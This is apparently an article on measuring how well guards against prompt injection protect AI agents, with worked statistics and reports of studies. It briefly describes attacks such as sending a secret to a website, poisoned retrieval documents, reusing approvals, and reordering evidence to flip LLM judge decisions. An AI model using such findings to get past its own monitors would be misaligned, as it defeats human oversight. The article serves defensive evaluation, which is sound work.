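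To test whether the guard stopped the whole attack, evaluators should lift the first block, because later blocks occur in a run that the guard has already changed. The guard should then stay off for the rest of the replay. If evaluators lift only one block, the same guard may catch the next call, and the result would show how much that block mattered rather than how much the guard did. Any other guards should stay on, since they might have stopped the call anyway. The sealed copy must not stop the call by accident. If the attack sends a secret to a website, the copy needs a stand-in server that can receive it, or every replay will end without a breach.

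### When the restored state is wrong

Restoring the files alone doesn't restore the episode. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that lets agents return to earlier points in a task, restores both the environment and the text that the model had read. It takes earlier model outputs and tool results from a log instead of generating them again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) restarts the agent program and feeds it the recorded results until it reaches the chosen point. If the program makes a call that doesn't match the record, the replay stops. If every call matches, the live model and tools take over at that point. The method guarantees a faithful reconstruction only if the agent program always responds the same way to the same results, and if external state is reset, isolated or restored.

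A snapshot can be incomplete even when copies restored from it agree with one another. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a fixed script in place of the agent and restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

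The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 states matched the original run. Comparing the copies with each other would never have revealed the problem, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing them with an unedited continuation of the live run. The script reached the same final result in every case, and nobody has measured whether such differences would change a real agent's behavior.

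Evaluators who report only the share of continuations that end in a breach need replays that do so as often as continuations of the live run would, but they don't need an exact copy of one future. In the invented example, they could check their replays against the two arms. If they replayed each of the 84 clean episodes with a block and added up each episode's share of replays that ended in a breach, the total should be between 48 and 54. A total far outside this range would suggest that the replays are not faithful, or that the guard changes the agent's behavior even when it doesn't block.

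### What chance leaves open

If 70% of the continuations from a block end in a breach, the actual episode might still have been one of the other 30%. Running more continuations would make the 70% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show what would have happened in that episode. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model always output its most likely next token, doesn't solve this problem for hosted models. Shah explains that their outputs still vary because of rounding and the way providers batch requests. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can replay an episode exactly.

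In the version of Lewis's theory for chancy events, one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. By this standard, a block that raised the chance of a clean ending from 30% to 95% was a cause of that ending, even though the episode might have ended well anyway. Calling the block a cause in this sense is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying the attack would have succeeded without the block.

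Another approach is to hold the randomness fixed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) changes an agent's instructions and reruns it with the random numbers that selected the original words. It also estimates the randomness in the environment from the recorded run. This is closer to the single-case question, but it requires access to the model's random numbers. Also, once the model's input changes, the same random numbers no longer select the same words. Shah regards this as a hard problem and leaves it open.

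Same-luck replays can also mislead. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example of a four-step chain in which an early step affects the outcome both directly and through a later step. In about one run in ten, the later step reverses its response and the two influences cancel exactly, so changing the early step doesn't change the outcome. In such cases, a single same-luck replay without a breach doesn't prove that the guard has no influence.

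The agent's randomness matters least when the blocked call completes the attack by itself. To test the web request with the secret in its body, for example, evaluators can send it in the sealed copy, with all other guards on, and see whether the stand-in server receives the secret. If it does, the call needed no further decision by the agent to cause the breach. If the guarded episode also ended without a breach, the evaluators have good grounds for saying that the guard prevented this one.

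### Wordings for each kind of evidence

The table gives the wording that each kind of evidence supports, with figures from the invented example.

| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| A block in the guard's log | "The guard blocked a forbidden call." |
| A block and a clean ending | "The guard blocked a forbidden call, and no breach occurred in that episode." |
| Two guards that each denied the call | "Both guards denied the call, and either denial would have been enough." |
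| Two matched arms | "The guard lowered the breach rate by 24 points in this test." |
| Two matched arms and the bounds | "Between 26% and 32% of the clean guarded episodes were clean because of the guard." |
| The same, with the record of blocks | "If the guard changes nothing when it doesn't block, it prevented a breach in 57% to 64% of the clean episodes with a block." |
| Repeated continuations from the block | "From this point, X of N continuations ended in a breach with the guard off, and Y of N with it on." |
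| A blocked call that causes the breach by itself in a faithful copy with all other guards on, and a clean guarded episode | "The guard prevented this breach." |

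## Several guards at once

Companies often give an agent several guards. If evaluators remove only one, any attack that another guard also stops will still fail. Two guards that stop the same attacks can therefore each look useless when only one is removed, even if removing both would make breaches far more common.

### Two guards and four arms

A small invented case, separate from the earlier one, shows the arithmetic. Evaluators run 100 attack scenarios once in each of four arms.

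| Invented case | Breaches in 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| No guard | 40 |
| Guard A only | 10 |
| Guard B only | 12 |
| Both guards | 8 |

Together the guards prevent 32 breaches. But removing only A raises the number of breaches from 8 to 12, and removing only B raises it from 8 to 10, so single removals account for only 6 of the 32. Leaving chance aside, the other 26 are attacks that either guard would have stopped on its own.

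Testing each guard alone leads to the opposite error, because adding up the results overstates the guards' combined effect. Guard A alone prevents 30 breaches and guard B alone prevents 28, for a total of 58, but only 40 attacks succeed with no guards.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory named after Lloyd Shapley, averages a guard's effect over every order in which the guards could be added. Two guards have two orders, so each guard is added first once and second once:

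**A: (30 + 4) / 2 = 17**
**B: (28 + 2) / 2 = 15**

These values add up to 32. Each guard gets credit for the attacks it alone stops, plus half of the 26 that both stop.

| Calculation | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from the pair | 4 | 2 | How many more breaches would there be without this guard if the other stayed? |
| Add first | 30 | 28 | How many breaches would this guard prevent as the only one? |
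| Shapley value | 17 | 15 | How can the credit for 32 prevented breaches be divided? |

The relevant figure is 2 for deciding whether to switch off B today, and 28 for choosing a first guard for an unprotected agent. The Shapley value is not the right figure for either decision, because it averages two configurations and an agent runs in only one at a time. It is useful for ranking guards or dividing a budget.

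Guards can also depend on each other. Suppose one guard decodes disguised text and another recognizes attacks only in plain text. The decoder alone blocks no attacks, but removing it from the pair lets every disguised attack through. Adding up the effects of removing each guard overstates what the pair does together, because it counts the disguised attacks twice, while adding up the effects of each guard alone understates it, because it leaves those attacks out.

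### More than two guards

Each guard can be on or off, so *n* guards have 2ⁿ combinations. A full factorial design runs all of them, which takes 8 arms for three guards, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. At 200 episodes per arm, ten guards would need more than 200,000 episodes.

Removing each guard on its own takes far fewer arms than the 1,024 needed to test every combination of ten guards. It takes one arm with all the guards, one with none and one for each guard removed, or 12 in total. Stepwise addition starts with no guards and adds one at a time, as Red Hat did with its three levels of protection, and takes 11 arms. If evaluators suspect that guards overlap, they can also remove them in pairs, which adds 45 arms for ten guards.

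When guards are added one at a time, the effect credited to each depends on the order. In the invented case, B is credited with 28 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a check on the model's responses stops about 60% of the attacks that get past two earlier mechanisms. This figure describes the check's effect as the last step, but doesn't show how much the check would add if one of the earlier mechanisms were missing.

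Full factorial evaluations, which test every combination of guards, are rare. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) surveys 19 layered defenses against prompt injection. Sixteen of the evaluations removed or isolated components to measure their contributions, but the survey lists only one as testing every subset of its layers.

With three guards, it is practical to test every combination of guards on and off, which is called a full factorial design. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports such a test on a system that answers questions about building regulations. The system isn't an agent, but the method is the same. The attacker adds documents with false information to the system's library. A retrieval layer drops passages from unregistered documents, a graph layer corrects stored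 facts that contradict a table of official values, and a generation layer withholds answers that a second model can't confirm. The results cover 72 attacked questions, each asked three times.

| Layers on | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 85.7% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 44.9% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Retrieval and graph | 1.9% | 84.3% |
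| Retrieval and generation | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Graph and generation | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| All three | 0.0% | 16.7% |

The retrieval layer lowers attack success by 13.4 points when used alone, but removing it from the full stack raises attack success by only 4.6 points. The Shapley values calculated from these rates for reducing attack success are 9.3 points for the retrieval layer, 6.7 for the generation layer and −0.2 for the graph layer.

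The generation layer stopped attacks mostly by withholding answers. When used alone, it also cut correct answers to unattacked questions from 89.7% to 15.4%. Its Shapley value for breaches gives it a good share of the credit, but its value for correct answers is −52 points, compared with +27 for the retrieval layer. A system that does nothing scores well on breaches, and averaging over all orders doesn't correct for this, so evaluators should calculate Shapley values for completed work as well.

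### What "off" means in a chain of guards

Some guards receive only the cases that an earlier guard flagged as doubtful. Evaluators who remove such a guard have to decide what happens to those cases, and the result can depend heavily on that decision.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show this with a gateway from their own research group that screens text for prompt injection. They ran 25,000 prompts through it, with no agent behind it. Early filters sent 7,453 borderline prompts to a classifier. Turning the classifier off changed 674 of the gateway's decisions when the borderline prompts counted as allowed unless a later step blocked them. It changed 135 decisions when the prompts stayed unresolved, so the gateway blocked most of them. It changed only 12 under the gateway's own fallback, which treats a missing verdict as "malicious".

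To measure the effect of the classifier's verdicts separately from the handling of missing verdicts, they kept the classifier in place but replaced its answers with a constant. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while always answering "benign" changed 140, all for the worse. The classifier's answers could therefore affect at most 152 prompts, all of them attacks, so even a perfect classifier in this position could not have done better than always answering "malicious".

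A much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions when it replaced the final classifier, but 1,015 when it was used at an earlier stage. About 97% of the prompts that got through the earlier filters to the final classifier were attacks, and strict release rules kept nearly all of them blocked regardless of its output. In a test that made only a single removal, several hundred detections that came from those rules could easily have been attributed to the classifier.

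Only one of the 19 evaluations in the survey describes what happened to the inputs of a removed stage. Evaluators who remove a guard from a chain should report this, and they can also run the chain with the guard's output fixed at each of its two possible answers.

### A guard, a sandbox and a mediator

Singh and Srinivasa tested combinations of controls on a coding agent, using one local model. Their pilot ran seven attack tasks and four harmless ones twice in each of five configurations, for 110 runs. A larger set of 300 runs used 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones.

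B0 has neither the guard nor the sandbox, B1 has only the guard, and B2 has only the sandbox. B3 has both, along with the mediator that sends requests the guard has approved. B4 adds a check that blocks any outgoing text containing a complete line from a sensitive file.

| Configuration | Harm, pilot (of 14) | Harmless tasks done, pilot (of 8) | Harm, larger set (of 36) | Harmless tasks done, larger set (of 24) |
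|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0: neither | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| B1: guard | 2 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| B2: sandbox | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| B3: both, with mediator | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| B4: B3 plus text check | 0 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

Singh and Srinivasa counted harm by checking the effects of each run rather than relying on the controls' own logs of blocked calls. Each run had a new fake secret and two local servers, one approved and one not, that recorded what they received. They searched these records for the secret and compared the protected files before and after the run. They also counted contact with the unapproved server as harm.

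In the pilot, the sandbox alone had no harmful runs. Adding the mediator restored the legitimate uploads but also delivered secrets in two runs. B1 and B3 each had 2 harmful runs out of 14 attacked runs, so comparing only those two arms makes the sandbox appear to do nothing.

In the larger set, the sandbox provided some benefit even with the mediator. With the guard alone, four runs disclosed a secret and two changed protected files. In B3, four runs still disclosed a secret, but none changed protected files. The text check in B4 reduced the disclosures to two, both in the same scenario, where the agent sent the secret without the rest of its line.

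These configurations are not a full factorial design, because B3 includes a mediator that B1 and B2 lack. The drop from 12 harmful runs to 6 with the guard is also uncertain. Six attacked runs in B1 reached the ten-step limit, compared with two in B0, and none of those runs caused harm. The guard may have prevented some of the harm only by using up the agent's steps.

Measuring delivered text can miss encoded disclosures. In a separate set of 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa later found three that their scorer had missed. Including them raised the number of attacked runs with disclosures from 5 to 6 of 6 without controls, and from 2 to 4 of 6 with the guard. This reduced the guard's measured effect from three runs to two.

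A follow-up with 80 runs comes closer to a full set of four arms. It used a sandbox called OpenShell and a guard called SafeAgents, which has a scanner and a model that acts as judge.

| Configuration | Harmful runs | Scored attack runs (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 12 |
| SafeAgents | 4 | 8 |
| OpenShell | 0 | 12 |
| Both, no mediator | 0 | 9 |

Removing SafeAgents from the pair shows no change, because OpenShell alone reduced harm to zero. The comparison therefore can't show whether SafeAgents would help when OpenShell fails. The unscored runs also make the figures for SafeAgents alone uncertain. If all of them had ended in harm, SafeAgents alone would have had 8 harmful runs of 12 and the pair would have had 3.

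The runs went unscored because the judge produced no readable verdict. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed its inputs, the judge failed in the same 12 cases, each time reaching its 256-token limit before finishing. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it returned "block" for all 18 inputs it had received. The gap in the comparison came from the token limit and had nothing to do with the judge's ability to recognize attacks.

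### Removing 16 checks one at a time

Liu tested controls for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The tests included 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. In the attacks, a script made the forbidden requests, so the results do not depend on whether a model would have made them.

| Main configuration | Successful attacks (of 18) | Legitimate workflows completed (of 25) |
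|---|---|---|
| No execution controls | 18 | 25 |
| Controls on the connection | 11 | 24 |
| Central runtime | 0 | 25 |
| Separate gateway | 0 | 25 |

The central runtime and the gateway are separate programs that enforce the same rules, such as requiring a caller to have permission for the specific file or account. Liu made 16 versions of the runtime, each with one check removed, and ran all 43 cases on every version.

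Nine removals let at least one of the 18 attacks succeed. Removing the permission check had the largest effect, allowing six. The other seven removals allowed none, but six of those seven checks still had an effect, since removing them changed the outcome of separate tests that Liu wrote, each aimed at a particular check. The seventh removal was of the audit log, which records calls but doesn't block any.

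Removing a check may have no effect because another check stops the same attacks, or because the test set contains no attack that the check would stop. The second explanation seems more likely here for most of the removals that had no effect. The nine removals produced 18 new successes in total, the same as the number of attacks. If each success was a different attack, every attack depended on exactly one of those nine checks, and none tested the other seven.

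Liu counts an attack as prevented only if the forbidden effect is absent and the control's response accounts for its absence. A timeout, a crash or a failed setup makes the run inconclusive. This matters for replay attacks, in which an attacker reuses an already accepted approval. In a variant of the connection controls that declined every approval request, the legitimate first write never happened, so there was no accepted approval to reuse. Counting that run as prevention would have credited the variant with stopping an attack that never took place. Removing the runtime's approval check caused the same problem in three runs.

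Liu also tested a GPT model on the 24 live AgentDojo tasks, where the DeepSeek model reached four attacker goals without a controller. The GPT model received the attack text in 141 of 144 sessions but never attempted the attack, so removing the controllers could not change its breach count. Its own resistance affected the comparison as a second guard would. In nine guarded GPT sessions, the user's task failed although the matching session without a controller completed it. The controllers may have caused some of these failures, but others may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

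### Whether to keep a guard that shows no effect

The main argument for keeping a redundant guard is that other guards can fail. A guard may crash, someone may misconfigure it, or an attacker may find a way around it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends several independent controls that cover each other's failures. The invented case shows what this is worth. If A is down for a share *q* of the time, and B keeps working, then

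**expected effect of B = (1 − q) × effect with A on + q × effect with A off**

B prevents 2 breaches per 100 attacks when A is on and 28 when A is off. If A is down 5% of the time (*q* = 5%), B prevents 3.3 on average, so its role as a backup adds 65% to the 2 found by removing B alone. If *q* is 50%, the average is 15, which is B's Shapley value. The Shapley value therefore overstates what a backup like B contributes in practice when the guard it backs up works most of the time.

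The formula also shows why independence is important. If A and B run in the same program, one crash may disable both. They may also miss the same attacks. In the invented case, A misses 25% of the 40 attacks that succeed without guards, and B misses 30%. Both guards miss the same 8 attacks, but if their misses were independent, they would share only 3 (7.5%). The pair therefore protects less well than expected from their separate results.

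Redundancy can also arise by accident, which makes it easy to remove by mistake. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested different sets of controls on simple servers that imitated a language-model application. One attack needed several requests to extract sensitive data. With all the controls in place, a rate limit interrupted the attack before it reached the filter meant to remove such data from responses. A test that removed only the filter would probably have shown no change. If a company then dropped the filter, an engineer who later raised the rate limit to serve more customers could expose the data without knowing it.

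Sometimes every layer contributes. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time with all three layers and 22.4% with the best pair. All three together also raised fewer false alarms than two of the pairs, because an earlier layer reduced the mistakes of a later one.

But more layers can make a system less safe. *TRIS* (2026) tested a system that looks up documents to answer questions. One type of attack succeeded 3% of the time with two of the layers and 9% of the time with all three. The study attributes the increase to the added layer filtering out good documents. However, that layer helped against attackers who knew more about the system, so whether to keep it depends on the expected attacker.

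The same stack of guards can also help one model and hurt another. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which simulates agents in a control room, tested a stack with two models in the same setting. The stack cut attack success by 16.7 points with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, so defense in depth does not justify using it with Haiku.

A layer that works may still block too much legitimate work to be worth adding. Liu added ChainCaps, a control that restricts what an agent may send after reading sensitive data, to the gateway, which already stopped all 18 attacks. ChainCaps stopped one extra transfer in a separate test but also blocked one of the 25 legitimate workflows, a meeting summary that had nothing to do with the data. A bank might accept that tradeoff, but a company whose agents handle few secrets probably wouldn't.

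Evaluators therefore shouldn't drop a guard just because removing it alone had no effect, or keep it just because it is called a backup. They should turn off the guard that supposedly does the same job and test the doubtful one again. If it now reduces breaches, it is a working backup, and its owners can weigh that benefit against the lost work and delay it causes. If it still has no effect, evaluators should write an attack that only this guard ought to stop, as Liu did for the individual checks. If the guard fails that test too, its owners should remove it unless it serves some other purpose.

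There can be legitimate reasons to keep a guard that does not further reduce measured attack success. In *RAGuard* (2026), one of two layers reduced measured attack success to zero on its own. The study kept the second layer because it improved the ranking of search results when the document collection contained poisoned text. Developers can record reasons like this in advance. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose an automated test that rejects a new software version if a stage does no better than always giving the same answer, unless the developers have declared that stage redundant.

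## How large a difference must be

Even if a guard does nothing, the two arms will rarely have the same number of breaches, because an agent can act differently each time it runs a scenario. Before crediting the guard with a difference, evaluators need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. They also need to account for seemingly irrelevant details, such as the order of the agent's tool list, because these can change the outcome of many attacks.

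### The paired table

In the invented example, each of the 200 scenarios ran once per arm, so every guarded episode has an unguarded partner.

| Invented example | Guarded: breach | Guarded: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unguarded: breach** | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| **Unguarded: no breach** | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| **Total** | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The 144 scenarios that ended the same way in both arms don't favor either arm, so the evidence comes from the other 56. If the guard made no difference, a breach that occurred in only one arm would be equally likely to fall in either, like a coin toss, and the 56 scenarios would split roughly 28 to 28. They split 52 to 4. *McNemar's test* calculates how likely a fair coin is to produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

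**p = 2 × (chance of at most 4 heads in 56 tosses) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹**

That is about 1 in 100 billion, so chance is not a serious explanation here.

The 52 scenarios can't all be counted as prevented breaches, because even with a useless guard, some scenarios would by chance have a breach only in the unguarded run. About as many would have a breach only in the guarded run, and McNemar's test relies on this symmetry.

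*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions of the test. The choice doesn't matter for a split of 52 to 4, but it can when fewer pairs differ. In one of the paper's medical examples, 22 of 161 patients changed, 16 in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact version, which is the coin calculation above, gives p = 0.053, just above the usual 5% threshold. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split and gives p = 0.035, which is below the threshold. The exact version is too cautious: with a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, its actual rate never went much above 3.5%. The mid-p version stayed within 5% in all 9,595 situations tested and missed fewer real effects, so it is the better default for small evaluations.

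A p-value doesn't tell a company how much the guard helps. For that, evaluators can calculate an interval, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models on the same questions. Each scenario scores 1 if only the unguarded run had a breach, −1 if only the guarded run had one, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.24, or 24 points, and its uncertainty follows from how much the scores vary:

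**standard error = √(variance of the scores ÷ number of scenarios) = √(0.2235 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.34 points**

**95% interval = 24 ± 1.96 × 3.34 ≈ 17 to 31 points**

Pairing usually narrows the interval, because scenarios that are easy to attack in one arm tend to be easy in the other, and this shared variation cancels when one arm's results are subtracted from the other's. Here pairing lowered the standard error only slightly, from 3.65 points to 3.34, because the guard stopped most of the attacks and so the outcomes in the two arms were only weakly correlated.

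### Repeated runs of one scenario

Running 200 scenarios five times each gives evaluators 1,000 episodes per arm, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much a rerun adds. They replayed AgentDojo episodes exactly up to the point where the agent first read the attack, then let the agent continue from there several times. When a small Qwen3 agent acted without written reasoning, it usually followed a given attack either every time or never. Differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between reruns for the other 9%. With reasoning switched on, the starting points' share fell to 62%.

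If *r* is that share, then *n* scenarios with *K* runs each are worth about

**n × K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)**

independent runs for estimating the breach rate in one arm. For the 1,000 episodes, this is about 215 runs when *r* is 91% and 287 when it is 62%. Complete reruns may be worth somewhat more, since the agent's behavior can also vary before it reads the attack. But an evaluator who enters all 1,000 episodes into the formula for independent runs will get an interval that is far too narrow.

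The remedy is to treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. For each scenario, evaluators average the runs within each arm and subtract one average from the other. They then calculate the standard error from the 200 differences. Whatever a scenario contributes equally to both arms still cancels, and extra runs make each difference more precise without being counted as extra scenarios.

Scenarios can also be related to each other. In AgentDojo, for example, many security cases share a user task or an attacker goal. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, first treating the questions as independent and then grouping them by passage. The grouped standard error was three times as large. Evaluators can also handle groups with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. *A Calibrated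 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* draws whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, instead of individual paraphrases. Evaluators testing a guard can similarly draw whole groups of related scenarios.

Reruns are still useful, especially for agents that reason before acting. Jia and colleagues found that for such agents, two runs of the same case could disagree up to 35% of the time. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Beyond ten runs, more reruns add little because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

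Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to avoid reruns. At that setting, a scenario in which the agent causes a breach 60% of the time may end in a breach every time, and one with a rate of 40% may never end in one. This removes the noise between runs but increases the differences between scenarios, and it tests the agent with different settings from those people will use.

### Rare breaches

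A guarded arm can show no breaches even if its true breach rate is above zero. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of 100 clean runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 100 clean runs, evaluators can therefore rule out rates well above 3% with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. Statisticians use the *rule of three* for this: *n* independent runs without a breach are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n*.

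Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox, discussed in the previous section, had no harmful outcomes in 36 attacked runs when used alone. If those runs were independent, the true rate of harmful outcomes could still be as high as about 8%. But the runs came from 18 tasks, each run twice, and if the second run just repeated the first, the limit would be about 15%.

Rare breaches also make guards hard to compare. Miller gives a formula for planning an evaluation. If the outcomes in the two arms are unrelated apart from the breach rates, it becomes

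**runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [u(1 − u) + g(1 − g)] ÷ (u − g)²**

where *u* is the unguarded breach rate and *g* the guarded one. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the guard does nothing, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size.

| Breach rate without the guard | With the guard | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | about 36 |
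| 2% | 0.5% | about 860 |

The guard removes 80% of breaches in the first case and 75% in the second, yet the second needs 24 times as many runs. This is because the difference to detect is 16 times smaller and the formula divides by its square, while the noise shrinks much less. Both run counts rely on a normal approximation, which is rough when breaches are few, and 36 runs would produce only about 11 breaches without the guard and 2 with it. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the same calculation, and can also run a simulation when outcomes in the two arms are related.

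With only 200 runs per arm, the second guard would reduce the expected number of breaches from 4 to 1. If all five breaches occurred in different scenarios, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.375. An evaluator who concluded that the guard has no effect would be wrong, because the experiment was too small to detect the effect. Stronger attacks raise the unguarded breach rate, which often solves this problem with fewer resources than hundreds of extra runs would take.

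### Details that should not matter

Reruns show only how much results vary when nothing changes. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, also made harmless changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general reminder to use the tools. They tested three models on 150 tool-calling tasks without attacks. Average scores barely moved, but the changes affected which tasks succeeded. The paper's estimate that rewording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns is inflated, because it compares the spread of single outcomes with the spread of an average over 150 tasks. On a common scale, the paper's figures imply that rewording changed between 0.3% and 4.4% of outcomes and a rerun at most 1.5%. Rewording clearly changed more outcomes than a rerun for two of the models and about as many for the third.

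Bounite and Iklassov study this problem for attacks and defenses in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026). They call such details *content-free state*, meaning anything about a run that carries no information about the agent, the attack or the defense being tested. Examples are the order of the tools, which server runs the model, and the rule for scoring a run that crashed.

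The main test uses Agent Security Bench, which has 400 cases. In each one, an agent such as a financial analyst has two harmless tools and one tool planted by the attacker. The benchmark's code collects the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order. Their order depends on the *hash seed*, a random number that Python normally draws each time it starts, so the seed determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last.

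All seven agents in the study produced identical outcomes when rerun with the same seed on the same server, but not when the seed changed. The table shows how many outcomes changed on average between two seeds, how far the attack success rate moved across all the seeds tried, and what happened when Bounite and Iklassov fixed the order.

| Agent | Outcomes changed between two seeds | Range of attack success across seeds | Attack success, attacker's tool first | Attack success, attacker's tool last |
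|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 points | 48.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 points | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 points | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 points | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 points | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 points | 9.0% | 11.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two seeds that differed most had different outcomes in 17% of cases. The attack success rate changed much less, because the attacks that started to succeed were mostly offset by others that started to fail. Tool order explains all of these differences, since the outcome was the same whenever two seeds put a case's tools in the same order.

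Sorting the tools by name makes the order stable but introduces a bias. The attacker's tools in this benchmark have capitalized names like DiagnosisManipulation, while the harmless tools have lowercase names. Capital letters usually sort before lowercase ones, so the attacker's tool always comes first. Reverse sorting puts it last, which lowers attack success against Llama-3.1-8B by almost 19 points. The order also changes the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, which is 0.4 points with one order and 12.6 points with the other.

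The result for Mistral-Nemo-12B also illustrates the grouping problem. If each case is treated as a separate unit, the effect of sorting is significant (p = 0.0002). But the 400 cases come from only ten agent roles. Attack success was higher under sorting for six roles and lower for two, and p rises to 0.41 when the role is treated as the unit.

These numbers come mostly from one benchmark with an unusual flaw. In InjecAgent, another benchmark, the tool order is fixed and a new seed changed nothing. In AgentDojo, the seed affects the agent's input in only 35 of 726 cases, and it changed 6 of those for Llama-3.1-8B. The server can also matter, since two with identical settings differed in 116 of 397 InjecAgent outcomes. Evaluators should therefore run both arms on the same server, or first check that the servers give the same results.

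Guards that use a language model as judge have a similar weakness. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven such judges the same evidence about 98 proposed actions in different orders. Six of the judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh on 7%. Someone submitting a request might therefore get it approved by rearranging the evidence. When the researchers required a judge's decisions to agree across three random orders, contradictory decisions nearly disappeared, but the judges then failed to decide on 5% to 65% of the actions.

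### A worst-case margin

The *sandwich defense* is a defensive prompt that repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered attack success by 4.5 points with one seed and by 1.8 points with another. To find out whether the seed alone could have produced such an effect, Bounite and Iklassov counted the outcomes that changed between the two seeds. There were 59 without the defense and 44 with it, out of 400 each:

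**margin = (59 + 44) ÷ 400 ≈ 25.8 points**

Under the margin test, the defense counts as having an effect only if the measured effect exceeds the margin at both seeds. The table shows some of the results. A negative effect means that attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it.

| Defense and agent | Effect at the two seeds (points) | Margin | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning around the task, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 26.2 and 25.1 | 6.2 | yes |
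| Markers around the task, Qwen3.5-9B | 8.2 and 8.5 | 5.2 | yes |
| Markers around the task, Qwen3-8B | −18.0 and −20.5 | 8.0 | yes |
| Sandwich, Qwen3-32B | 18.5 and 16.0 | 21.0 | no |
| Sandwich, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 and 1.8 | 25.8 | no |

The test is conservative because the margin counts every changed outcome as if it had moved against the effect, though most of the changes cancel out. The sandwich defense on Qwen3-32B fails the test, although its effect is many times the 1.8 points by which that agent's attack success varied across four seeds. When Bounite and Iklassov artificially made attacks fail in one arm of the Llama-3.1-8B runs, the margin test missed effects of up to 10 points every time.

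The margin is cautious because a fixed order can push nearly all the changed outcomes the same way. When sorting replaced reverse sorting for Llama-3.1-8B, 93 outcomes changed, 84 of them in the attacker's favor. Someone who wants a defense to look good could also choose a favorable order. But the margin is much stricter than necessary for evaluators who draw the order at random.

Passing the test only makes the seed an unlikely explanation for the direction of the effect, assuming the arms match in every other respect. It doesn't prove that the defense caused the effect. The margin covers only changes as large as the one between the two seeds tried. Over three to six seeds, 1.5 to 2.3 times as many outcomes turned out to depend on the seed. When Bounite and Iklassov recalculated the margins from the most different pair of seeds, one of the five effects that had passed failed.

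### Averaging over random orders

It is better to randomize the tool order. Bounite and Iklassov draw a random key and use it to shuffle the tools separately for each case. The same key always gives the same order, whatever the hash seed. With this method, a new hash seed no longer changed any outcome for any of the seven agents.

A new key still changes outcomes, about 14% of them for Llama-3.1-8B, but evaluators can average over several keys. For that agent, attack success averaged 38.1% over twelve keys, between the rates for the two sorted orders. Shuffling each case separately also makes the cases vary independently. A single hash seed affects the order in every case at once, which made the attack success rate vary more than a test for independent cases assumes.

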